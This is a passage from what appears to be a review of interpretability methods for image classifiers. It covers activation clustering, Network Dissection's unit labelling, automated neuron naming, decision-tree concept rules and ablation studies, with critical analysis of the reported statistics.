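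Carter and colleagues used the map to predict mistakes, which most work of this kind does not do. They plotted the activations that distinguish two similar classes and looked for images that seemed out of place. Between "grey whale" and "great white shark", one image on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball, perhaps because the same activations respond to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". A similar comparison suggested that the network uses its features for steam locomotives to recognise a scuba diver's air tank.

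They then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training pictures of the class in question. The network's classification changed to the predicted class for about two in five pictures, or one in two with the best corner and size for the patch. They also tried a patch of random noise as a control, to check that the effect did not come from just covering part of the picture. This is much better evidence than a cluster with a plausible name, because the prediction could have failed. But it does not give the map's overall success rate. Carter and colleagues chose the examples by hand, worked with one network, and report that some of the images in the map have no effect when pasted in.

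Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) drew a graph in *TopoAct* because they thought a flat map would hide some of the relations between groups. They took 300,000 vectors from InceptionV1, again one position per picture, and sorted them by length into 70 overlapping intervals. They clustered the vectors within each interval using DBSCAN, made each cluster a node, and joined nodes that shared vectors, which is possible because the intervals overlap. A branch in the graph means that a cluster splits in two as the overall strength of the activations changes.

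In one middle layer, a cluster of 381 vectors splits into a branch of animal legs and a branch of human faces. The most common classes in the cluster are "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig", which seem unrelated apart from the legs and faces in the photographs. The vectors from these branches were scattered across UMAP's two-dimensional map. To check that the split was real, Rathore and colleagues compared the vectors with about 86,000 neighbours and found that they formed separable clusters. This check reused the same sample, so it doesn't show whether another 300,000 pictures would produce the same branches. Rathore and colleagues say that the stability of the graphs needs more work, and they warn that users may adjust the settings until they see what they expect.

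### Groups defined by a few on/off states

The methods above compare activation values, which depend on scale. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, compare on/off patterns instead. The distance between two images is the number of units that are on for one and off for the other. In a convolutional layer, each cell of a channel's grid has its own on/off state, so position still matters.

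The method starts from one target picture and finds its nearest neighbours in the training data, usually five to ten pictures including the target. Call this set $S$. It then selects $t$ units, usually 9 to 15, whose states set $S$ apart from the remaining pictures:

$$\min_{N^*,\,p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\big[d(x,p)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\notin S}\big[d(y,p)\big],\qquad |N^*|=t$$

Here $N^*$ is the set of selected units, $p$ lists the required states, and $d$ counts the selected units whose state differs from $p$. The objective is a sum with one term per unit, so each unit can be scored separately, without searching the enormous number of possible selections. Chang and colleagues consider only units that have the same state throughout $S$. For such a unit, the first expectation contributes nothing, and the second contributes the share of other pictures in which the unit has the opposite state.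 The best selection is therefore the $t$ units with the largest shares. The resulting group, called a relaxed decision region, contains every picture that matches all $t$ states.

Because the objective treats units separately, the method can select several that exclude the same pictures. Suppose two units exclude the same 90 per cent of the other pictures, and a third excludes 60 per cent, including the 10 per cent that the first two miss. With $t=2$, the method selects the first two and leaves 10 per cent of the other pictures in the group. Combining the third unit with either of the first two would leave none.

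Cosine distance compares only the directions of two activation vectors. By this measure, the second-closest picture to a photograph of people on a stage was a prayer rug. When activations were compared only as on or off, 375 training pictures were closer to the photograph than the rug was. For a broader test, Chang and colleagues used networks that classified pictures only as cats or dogs, and checked whether the groups around 50 random target pictures matched the breeds. The table gives the groups' purity, the average share of pictures with the target's breed.

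| How the group was formed | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected units, neighbours by on/off distance | 0.351 | 0.408 | 0.346 |
| Neighbours by on/off distance alone | 0.303 | 0.328 | 0.329 |
| Selected units, neighbours by cosine distance | 0.309 | 0.307 | 0.346 |
| Neighbours by cosine distance alone | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.283 |
| Selected units, neighbours by Euclidean distance | 0.241 | 0.252 | 0.303 |
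| Neighbours by Euclidean distance alone | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.275 |

Selecting units improved the groups for every network and distance. On/off states also gave better groups than activation values in nearly every comparison, though on MobileNetV2 they had no advantage over cosine distance after unit selection. Even the best groups consisted mostly of other breeds.

The networks did not need the breed to answer "cat" or "dog", so high purity shows that a layer separates breeds but not that the classifier uses them. Chang and colleagues also apply the method to individual mistakes, by replacing the comparison set with pictures of the correct class. For a French bulldog that the network called a Saluki, the pictures in the group all show long legs, so they attribute the mistake to the legs. For some other mistakes, they compared the result with reasons that human annotators had recorded. Agreement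 with an annotator makes an explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the annotator saw only the photograph and not the network's computation.

### What the clusters depend on

Clusters, like other activation statistics, depend on the probe dataset. Bäuerle and colleagues found a cluster of night scenes in CIFAR-10's training pictures but not in its test pictures. The number of clusters generally rose with the number of pictures, so it does not measure how many concepts a layer contains.

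*Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar dependence when clustering a transformer's attention heads, rather than its input pictures, by their activations. In the mid-sized transformer ViT-B, one cluster consists of heads from the last three layers when the inputs come from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, but the corresponding cluster for ImageNet pictures has heads from all over the network.

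The groupings also depend on the settings. In a language-model example in *Circuit Insights* (2025), lowering one clustering parameter from 0.8 to 0.7 replaced a single cluster with two smaller ones and left the remaining inputs ungrouped. Carter and colleagues warn that their map depends on the projection settings and grid cell size. They first tried k-means and DBSCAN but rejected them because the rendered averages looked worse to them, an aesthetic judgment that doesn't measure accuracy.

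Whole-layer clustering also has trouble with features that combine freely. Bäuerle and colleagues found fewer clusters in early layers, and those clusters were harder to interpret. They suggest that pictures rarely share the same mixture of colours and line segments. Simple counting supports this. Ten independent features that are each present or absent allow 1,024 combinations, or about 12 pictures per combination in a sample of 12,000. Twenty features allow over a million combinations, so almost every picture would have a unique one. A layer can therefore represent each of its features clearly and still produce hardly any clusters. Carter and colleagues describe the same limit for their maps, which show the combinations that occur in the data but not the parts that make them up.

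### Sharing a cluster and sharing a reason

In the network that tests whether two inputs differ by more than 0.5, similar activations do not guarantee the same answer. Dividing each unit by its largest value over the four inputs (2, 1), (4, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) gives these distances from (2, 1):

| Compared with | Distance | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.39 | same |
| (4, 1) | 0.78 | different |
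| (1, 2) | 1.05 | different |

The network classifies (2, 1) as "different", but the nearest neighbour of (2, 1) is the only input classified as "same". The distances also include the unit for the sum of the inputs, although that unit has no effect on the score. In a real layer, the clustering step doesn't show which units have no effect.

Predicting a classifier's answers from its clusters shows how closely the two are related. *Cluster Paths* applies k-means to several layers and describes each picture by the sequence of clusters it falls into. For a small convolutional network that sorts portraits into five hair classes, a second model given only which of the last layer's five clusters each picture fell into reproduced 71 per cent of the network's answers. Adding the earlier layers' clusters raised this to 81 per cent, and dividing the last layer into 15 clusters raised it to about 90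 per cent. The clusters therefore keep most of the information that determines the answer.

The visible property that a group shares may still be irrelevant to the network's decision. One group in the same experiment contains grey-haired men in formal suits, and *Cluster Paths* concludes that attire and hair shade very likely guided the decision. But if grey-haired men in the dataset tend to wear suits, a network that used only hair would produce the same group. The paper describes its paths as statistical correlation rather than proof of cause.

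Cluster assignments can also change when the classifier's answer stays the same. When pictures were randomly shifted by up to 5 per cent and resized by up to 10 per cent, the hair classifier's accuracy was 92 per cent, but only 78 per cent of the cluster assignments matched those for the original pictures. *Cluster Paths* presents this as an early warning of trouble inside the network, but it could equally mean that some of the boundaries between clusters are irrelevant to the classification.

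### Clustering in vision transformers

Bäuerle and colleagues expected their method to work on transformers but tested it only on convolutional networks. On/off distances are not easy to apply to networks whose activations are rarely exactly zero. Methods that compare activation values do run on transformers. For example, Rathore and colleagues applied their graphs to BERT, a text transformer, and found branches that separate "me" from "my".

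*Cluster Paths* groups the activations of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet into 20 clusters in each of three blocks and 100 at the output. Of the 800,000 possible sequences of clusters, 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common account for 47 per cent of the pictures. A language model named the differences between neighbouring clusters. In the first block it gave names such as "cool blue hues", and four blocks later it distinguished clear skies from cloudy backgrounds. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) reports a similar order, from colours to objects, for single neurons in vision transformers. The 90 per cent agreement with the classifier's answers was measured on the small hair network, so it doesn't show how much these 160 clusters retain.

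A transformer also offers more vectors to cluster, because each patch has a token and the key, query and value that the attention step computes from it. Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, ran k-means on all four kinds of vector in ten vision transformers, eight of them trained without labels. They coloured every patch by its cluster and compared the colours across many pictures. The colours follow the objects if the clusters depend on content, but stay in the same places in every picture if the clusters depend on position.

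Keys from the transformer MAE, which learned by filling in hidden patches, showed this second pattern. Patches from the bottom-left corner fell into one cluster whatever they depicted. Keys from DINO, a transformer with a different training method, followed content much more closely. To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues computed how much information a patch's position $P$ gives about its cluster $C$, as a share of the uncertainty about the cluster:

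$$\frac{I(P;C)}{H(C)}$$

The ratio is 0 if position gives no information about the cluster and 1 if position determines it. Some dependence is natural, since sky is usually at the top of a photograph, so Yu and colleagues computed the same ratio for human labels of the picture regions. When they compared keys, every model had a higher ratio than the labels. Even the large version of DINOv3 had strong position effects at the borders of the picture, and Yu and colleagues suggest that these effects explain why it separated objects less well than the smaller version.

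In the ordinary supervised classifier and CLIP, clusters in deeper layers lost fine detail. In most of the models, the clusters matched objects best in an intermediate layer, so the layer closest to the output is not necessarily the easiest to describe.

Averaging over patches can remove part of the position effect. If position adds the same vector to a given patch in every picture, it adds the same constant to every picture's average, and this constant cancels when one average is subtracted from another. Neither taking the maximum over patches nor clustering individual patches cancels the effect in this way, so a cluster named "grass" may just contain the bottom row of every photograph.

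## Observing single units and naming what they respond to

Grouping pictures shows the distinctions a whole layer captures. To find out what one unit responds to, researchers read down its column of the activation table and look for a concept that accounts for the high values. A person can do this by eye for a few hundred units, but ResNet-50's last convolutional layer alone has 2,048. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced inspection by eye with a score that a computer can calculate for every unit and every concept on a list.

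### Matching a unit's map to labelled regions

The probe dataset, Broden, merges several image collections in which people had labelled objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images, and a program added a colour name to each pixel. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, and one pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

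Bau and colleagues run all the pictures through a trained network and record the grids of each unit $k$. They then find the value $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset. After enlarging each grid to the size of the label mask, they mark every pixel that reaches $T_k$ and compare the marked pixels with the pixels of each concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

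Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels marked in picture $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set labelled with the concept. The concept with the highest intersection over union (IoU) becomes the unit's label if its score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit marks 600 pixels in a photograph with a 900-pixel airplane, and 300 of the marked pixels lie on the airplane. The union is 600 + 900 − 300 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU for this photograph is 0.25. In a second photograph the unit misses a 1,500-pixel airplane, and in a third it marks 300 pixels on a bird. Across all three photographs, the overlap is 300 pixels and the union is 3,000, so the IoU is 0.10. The third photograph counts only because it has an object label. The sums skip pictures that have no label of the concept's type, so some false alarms don't lower the score.

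The cut-off of 0.04 looks very low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that it comes without an explanation. Some scores are low because every unit, by construction, marks only about 0.5 per cent of positions. If grass covers 5 per cent of the pixels, a unit whose marks all land on grass still scores only 0.10, and a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent can't reach 0.04.

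But a unit can also pass with a poor match. For a concept that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels, an IoU of 0.04 means that fewer than 8 per cent of the unit's marked pixels lie on the concept. That is about 15 times the rate for random marks, but Bau and colleagues call such units "detectors", which suggests a much closer match. The units they chose as examples for their project page score between 0.058 and 0.293. They report that other cut-offs leave the ranking of networks unchanged, which supports comparisons between networks but not the label of any particular unit.

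### How many units receive a label

MIT CSAIL's results page *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists labelled units in the last convolutional layer of what appears to be AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise scenes. The 99 labelled units make up 39 per cent of the layer. They cover only 61 concepts because many units share a label, with six matching "tree" and five matching "grass".

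Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, marked the top 1 per cent of positions instead, and scored the units of a VGG-16 scene classifier against 1,825 concepts. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Each unit gets at most one label, so at least 93 units, or 18 per cent, matched a concept. The true share is higher because several units matched "airplane" and several matched "head". Units two layers earlier matched fewer object classes (28) but slightly more parts (25).

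Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, counted the distinct concepts that units in each network's last convolutional layer detected. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This count favours layers with many units, and VGG-16 came first when Zhou and colleagues divided by the number of units. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* similarly reports that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the cut-off for any concept.

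Bau and colleagues also paid raters to judge the algorithm's labels. People had already written short descriptions of the units in a scene-trained AlexNet after looking at the image patches that activated each unit most. For the units whose written descriptions were confirmed, raters saw 15 patches and voted on whether a phrase described most of them, without knowing whether a person or the algorithm had supplied it.

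| Layer of AlexNet | Units with a valid human description | Raters accept the human description | Raters accept the Network Dissection label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels are weakest in the first layer, where Broden's colour and texture labels rarely match a person's description. Even in the fifth layer, raters accepted only 39 per cent of the texture labels, against 75 per cent of the object labels. Some disagreements are more about wording than substance. For one fourth-layer unit, the algorithm assigned the label "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". The raters always judged a label against the unit's strongest responses only.

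Single units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer match human concepts much better than random directions in that layer do. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the layer's 256 units with 256 random combinations of them, all at right angles to each other. The combinations matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts, although the classifier loses nothing from such a rotation because the next layer can undo it exactly. However, random directions are a weak comparison in 256 dimensions, and a direction chosen to fit a concept could still match it better than any single unit does.

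The alignment also depends on how the network was trained. When batch normalisation, a rescaling step also used in ResNets, was added to AlexNet, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, but the number of concepts matched by individual units seemed to fall considerably. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for a network to rotate its features during training so that they no longer line up with individual units. A low count of labelled units therefore does not indicate a poor classifier.

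### Labelled units as detectors

Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier has the label "airplane", with an IoU of 0.09. The classifier was trained only on scene labels such as "runway" and "hangar", with no label for airplanes. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet by classifying an image as an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4. The average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else was 85.6 per cent.

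An accuracy of 85.6 per cent is impressive for one unit, but it doesn't account for how rare airplanes are. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so 1,000 typical pictures would contain about two. If the unit is right 85.6 per cent of the time on both airplanes and other pictures, it would exceed the threshold for an average of 1.7 airplanes and about 144 other pictures. Only one in 85 of the pictures that activate it this strongly would show an airplane.

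Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found this kind of problem more widely. They examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection counts as object detectors, and found poor hit rates (how often a unit responded to its object) and high false-alarm rates (how often it responded to something else). The label "airplane" is therefore better read as "responds to airplanes more than to any other concept on the list" than as "responds if and only if there is an airplane". Either way, only ablation can show whether the classifier uses the unit.

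### Names without outlined regions

Network Dissection needs pictures with a mask for every concept, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, and such pictures are expensive. In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced hand-drawn masks with outlines from a segmentation network. Any collection of photographs can then serve as the probe dataset, but the outlines are rough. The segmentation network's average IoU against human labels was 23.4 per cent for objects, so a mismatch between a unit's activations and an outline could come from an error in either.

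CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, does not use outlines. It uses CLIP to score every probe picture against every word on a list, then names the unit after the word whose scores best match the unit's activations across the pictures. Extending the vocabulary only requires adding words to the list.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other methods that work without outlines. MILAN trains a network to write a description from pictures, and DnD uses large language models to write one. FALCON compares the most strongly activating pictures with weakly activating ones to remove spurious descriptions. WWW also uses where in the picture a unit is active and how much the unit contributes to predictions.

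These methods can produce a phrase such as "curly dense coat", which no segmentation dataset contains, but they have no masks to check it against. With masks, anyone can count the pixels that the unit marks outside the concept and the pixels of the concept that it fails to mark. Without them, the name's accuracy depends on the model that supplied it. A score for a whole picture also can't separate a wheel unit from a car unit very well, because most photographs of cars show wheels.

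### Why the strongest inputs misdescribe a unit

Most of these methods look mainly at a unit's strongest activations. Network Dissection discards all but the top 0.5 per cent of positions before making any comparison. The 20 pictures that activate a unit most strongly are 0.04 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, and all 20 can come from a single class, since each class has 50 pictures.

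A unit might have an activation of 10 for each of 50 school buses and 6 for each of 2,000 other yellow things. The 20 pictures that activate it most would all show school buses, and "school bus" would describe them correctly. But the buses would account for only 500 of the unit's total activation, and the other yellow things for 12,000. In the last layer of ResNet-50, each of those weaker responses also contributes to the class scores. Someone who relied on the name "school bus" would wrongly expect the unit not to respond to a lemon.

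One reply is to describe the full range of activations. Ji and colleagues report that La Rosa and colleagues and, separately, Oikarinen and Weng split a unit's range into bands and describe each one. For the unit above, the top band would be described as "school bus" and the band below it as "yellow". Ji and colleagues object that low activations can lead to ambiguous descriptions. They may be right, but if a unit's weak responses have no common theme, that is a fact about the unit, and leaving those responses out only makes the description tidier.

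Another reply is to test the name on new pictures. A name inferred from the top pictures implies that other pictures of the same thing will also activate the unit. Bau and colleagues tested the airplane unit this way, using real photographs from a different collection, ImageNet.

### How the probe dataset changes a unit's name

New pictures matter because the probe dataset limits which names a unit can get. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from their dataset, Broden, even if the concept is clear to a person. The unit may also get the name of a related concept that is in Broden, and that mistake is harder to notice than a missing label.

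Even with the same list of concepts, a unit can get different names from different sets of pictures. In the two-unit layer that stores stripes, water and wheels, the first unit responds equally to stripes and wheels. It would seem to detect stripes in a collection of wildlife photographs, where the top pictures would show zebras, and wheels in a collection of car park photographs. Either result would replicate on more pictures of the same kind, so a held-out sample from the same collection would not expose the problem.

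Bolukbasi and colleagues described this effect in 2021 in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences that most strongly activated a BERT unit seemed to share a simple meaning, but that apparent meaning changed with the collection of text the sentences came from. This evidence comes from language rather than images, but the two-unit example does not depend on the kind of input. For vision models, Ramaswamy and colleagues found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* that different probe datasets can lead to very different concept explanations of the same model.

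Fine-tuning can also change what a unit responds to, and therefore its name. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. One of the others changed from responding to white dogs to responding to waterfalls. Names recorded for a published network therefore can't be carried over to a fine-tuned version.

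### Select, Hypothesize and Verify

Ji and colleagues' naming method includes a test on new pictures. They work mainly on the layer just before the class scores. They first select units with a clear preference, meaning that the 99th percentile of a unit's activations on the probe dataset is more than 10 times the median. For each selected unit, they keep the 20 pictures that activate it most.

Ji and colleagues next propose names for what the unit responds to. They crop each picture to the region where the unit is most active and cluster the crops by visual similarity, using an automatic score to choose the number of clusters, so a unit that responds to two different things can get a separate name for each. CLIP then compares the crops in each cluster with a fixed list of concepts, and the two concepts with the highest average similarity become hypotheses.

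The method tests a hypothesis by giving the phrase to a text-to-image generator and running the resulting pictures through the classifier. The activation rate is the share of generated pictures for which the unit's activation exceeds the threshold for its top 1 per cent on the probe dataset. For one unit in ResNet-18, the method inferred "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" from strongly activating pictures. Their activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so only "curly dense coat" passed the test.

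For ResNet-50, with ImageNet's validation pictures as the probe dataset for all methods except Network Dissection, the average activation rates were:

| Method | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0% |
| MILAN | 46.1% |
| FALCON | 46.3% |
| WWW | 50.2% |
| DnD | 51.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% |
| Select, Hypothesize and Verify, without the last stage | 72.9% |
| Select, Hypothesize and Verify, complete | 86.3% |

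WWW, CLIP-Dissect and the new method chose names from the same list of about 3,000 common words. Ji and colleagues conclude that the names from their method activate the units about 1.5 times as often as those from the best earlier method. But the comparison makes the complete method look better than it is, because its verification step discards names with below-average rates and then averages only the rest. If four names have rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, the average is 0.6, and dropping the two below it raises the average to 0.9 without improving any name.

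The fairer figure is 72.9 per cent, still 15 points above CLIP-Dissect. Some of that lead may come from choosing units with a clear preference, which are probably easier to name.

Ji and colleagues don't report how many names pass the filter, but their averages imply an upper limit. If the 72.9 per cent covers the same names before filtering, at most 84 per cent of them can have passed, and only if every discarded name had a rate of zero. The real share is probably well below that. The threshold also depends on the batch, so a name with a rate of 0.6 would pass among names with low rates but fail among names with high rates.

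In a classifier's final layer, each unit stands for a known class, so the name a method gives a unit can be compared with the class name. On ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' names were about as close to the class names as CLIP-Dissect's, with best results of 0.791 and 0.794 respectively on a similarity scale based on CLIP. Their method has a large lead only on the activation rate, which it also uses to filter its own names. On the transformer ViT-B/16, their names were somewhat closer than CLIP-Dissect's on the CLIP scale (0.786 against 0.765).

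Passing the test shows that pictures of the concept activate the unit, but not that they are the only pictures that do. A generator asked for a curly dense coat will probably draw a dog, so a unit that responds to dogs of any kind could be mistaken for a coat unit. Ruling this out would also require generated pictures of smooth-haired dogs and of curly-haired sheep. The test is also limited by the kinds of pictures the generator can produce. For a network trained on satellite pictures, which look unlike the generator's output, the average rate fell to 75.5 per cent, against 84.4 per cent for a network trained on ordinary scenes.

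### Decision rules over several units

A concept may depend on several units at once, in which case no single unit should be named after it. Feature-Guided Analysis, which Gopinath and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the concept and searches for a combination of units that signals it. The method needs images labelled for whether the concept is present, but it doesn't need outlines. It records the activations of chosen layers and trains a decision tree to predict the label from them. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if unit 15 is at most 0.68 and unit 9 is at most 0.34, the concept is present".

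For each feature, the method keeps only rules with perfect precision on the training pictures, meaning that every picture that satisfied the rule had the feature. From these, it selects the rule with the highest recall, which is the share of pictures with the feature that satisfy the rule.

Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried to replicate the original results. One of the original networks was proprietary and the other unpublished, so they rewrote the method and applied it to MNIST digits and to microscope pictures of three types of lymphoma. These are the averages on test pictures:

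| Data | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport runways (original) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| Road scenes (original) | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| MNIST (replication) | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma (replication) | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

Formica and colleagues take the higher precision as support for wider use of the method, but their task was much easier than the original one. The original features included shadows on a runway and moving pedestrians, which were not output classes of the networks. In the replication, the features were output classes, such as "digit 3", or unions of them, such as "6 or 9".

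The layers they searched in the MNIST network include the ten class scores, and six of the ten single-digit rules begin with a condition on the digit's own score. The rule for 3, for example, first requires the score for 3 to exceed 7. They also removed misclassified pictures before building the trees, and for the lymphoma data they kept only patches that a network had classified with more than 95 per cent confidence. One would expect high precision under these conditions, so it is weak evidence of whether the method can find concepts that the network was never trained to output.

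In the replication, recall varied widely while precision hardly changed. Average recall rose from 60 to 82 per cent with a different MNIST network, and from 46 to 84 per cent with a second lymphoma network that added dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off. Training the same lymphoma architecture on different portions of the data changed recall by up to 23 points. So in these networks, a satisfied rule is a reliable sign of the feature, but an unsatisfied rule is weak evidence that the feature is absent, and how weak depends on the training run.

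This instability also weakens Formica and colleagues' suggestion that the network's reasoning doesn't follow human ideas of similarity. They tried all 375 combinations of two to four digits and found a better rule for "1 or 6" (94 per cent test recall) than for "6 or 9" (88 per cent). But they had retrained the network for this experiment to suit a different software version. Between the two trainings, the recall for "2 or 7" rose from 75 to 93 per cent, a change about three times as large as the gap between "1 or 6" and "6 or 9".

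## Intervention experiments on active units and directions

The name of the scene classifier's airplane unit describes its activations fairly well, but the classifier may not need that unit to recognise a runway. A unit can be strongly active without affecting the answer, as $h_3$ was in the network with two inputs.

Researchers usually use ablation to test how much a network relies on a unit. They fix the unit's output at zero or at its average and compare the network's accuracy on held-out images before and after. In a convolutional layer, they replace the unit's whole grid of outputs. They leave the rest of the network unchanged, so later layers cannot adapt to the intervention.

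### Zero or the average

Zero is an obvious replacement for a ReLU unit's output, because the unit outputs zero whenever it is off. But some units are never off. If a unit always outputs between 5 and 6, the later layers have never received a zero from it, and the damage may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the missing information. Replacing the output with the unit's average over a dataset, say 5.5, removes the information about the picture and stays within the normal range.

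For other units, the average is a less typical output than zero. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for one picture in twenty and zero for the rest. Its average is 0.5, which it never outputs. Setting the unit to zero changes nothing for 19 of the 20 pictures, whereas setting it to the average changes its output for all of them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two methods in convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, replacing more and more units. Using the average did significantly more damage than using zero, as one would expect if many units usually output zero. They used zero in their other experiments.

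The components of a transformer's residual stream take both positive and negative values, so zero has no special meaning there and the average is easier to defend as a replacement value.

### Class selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mostly to one class, which are among the easiest to name, matter more than other units. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

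$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for school buses and 1 for everything else has a selectivity index of 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average for every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class.

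Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from a small dense network for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They measured the damage by the test loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class, and compared it with each unit's selectivity, or how strongly the unit prefers one class. For MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The researchers concluded that explanations based on selective units, or on the inputs that activate a unit most, may be misleading.

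In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) suspected that test loss, being an average over all classes, was masking larger effects on individual classes. They removed units from versions of AlexNet and ResNet-18 trained on either ImageNet or 365 scene classes, and measured accuracy separately for each class. Removing a unit that responds to beds from AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced overall scene accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but reduced accuracy by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 points for "bedroom". Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points.

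The overall figure barely moves because each scene class has only 200 of the 73,000 validation pictures. A 23-point change on "youth hostel" is 46 pictures, or 0.06 points of overall accuracy. Averaging also makes units with broad effects look more important. With ten classes, if intervening on a unit lowers accuracy by 2 points in every class, overall accuracy falls twice as much as it would from a 10-point drop in one class alone.

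For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowers accuracy on at least one scene class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will be large partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control in which they rotated the layer's activations at random, removed one of the new directions, and rotated back. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did.

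In AlexNet's scene classifier, removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues would predict, but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible. But a unit's activations are only a rough guide to which class will lose the most accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model on three networks to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's match with labelled concepts. On the units of two other networks, it was right 38.7 per cent of the time, and using class selectivity instead gave 38.1 per cent. Both results are far better than guessing among the 365 classes.

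### Removing the units behind one class

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues started from a class and looked for the units that mattered to it. For each of the 365 scene classes, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that class. They ranked the units on training images, then removed groups of them and measured the effect on validation images, so that units ranked highly by chance would not inflate the result.

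For "ski resort", the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The class accuracy in the table is for distinguishing ski resorts from all other scenes on a balanced test, where random guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
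| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

A classifier that never predicts "ski resort" also scores 50 per cent on this test, because it is right about every scene that is not a ski resort. If false alarms are rare, an accuracy of 81.4 per cent means that the network recognises about 63 per cent of ski resorts, and 53.5 per cent means that it recognises about 7 per cent. Results for the other classes were similar. Removing the 20 most important units lowered average class accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

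Bau and colleagues chose the units by their measured effect and looked up the names afterwards. The experiment shows that a class depends on a few units and that the names of those units can make sense. It doesn't show that a unit's name predicts its importance. Removing every unit named "snow" might reduce accuracy on ski resorts less than removing the units they chose. Units that were important to many classes also matched labelled concepts more closely, which is some support for a general link.

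In a related experiment they did choose units by name, but in a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent and left the buildings in place. This is good evidence that a unit's name can match its effect, although these units help produce a picture, while a classifier's units respond to one.

In all three studies, removing one unit, or even 20, hardly changed overall accuracy on a large set of classes. Morcos and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that selective units deserve attention, but the class-by-class results show that a selective unit can be important to the few classes that use it. The bed unit is therefore relevant to explaining why a network predicted "youth hostel", even though someone compressing the network might reasonably delete it.

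### Units that cover for one another

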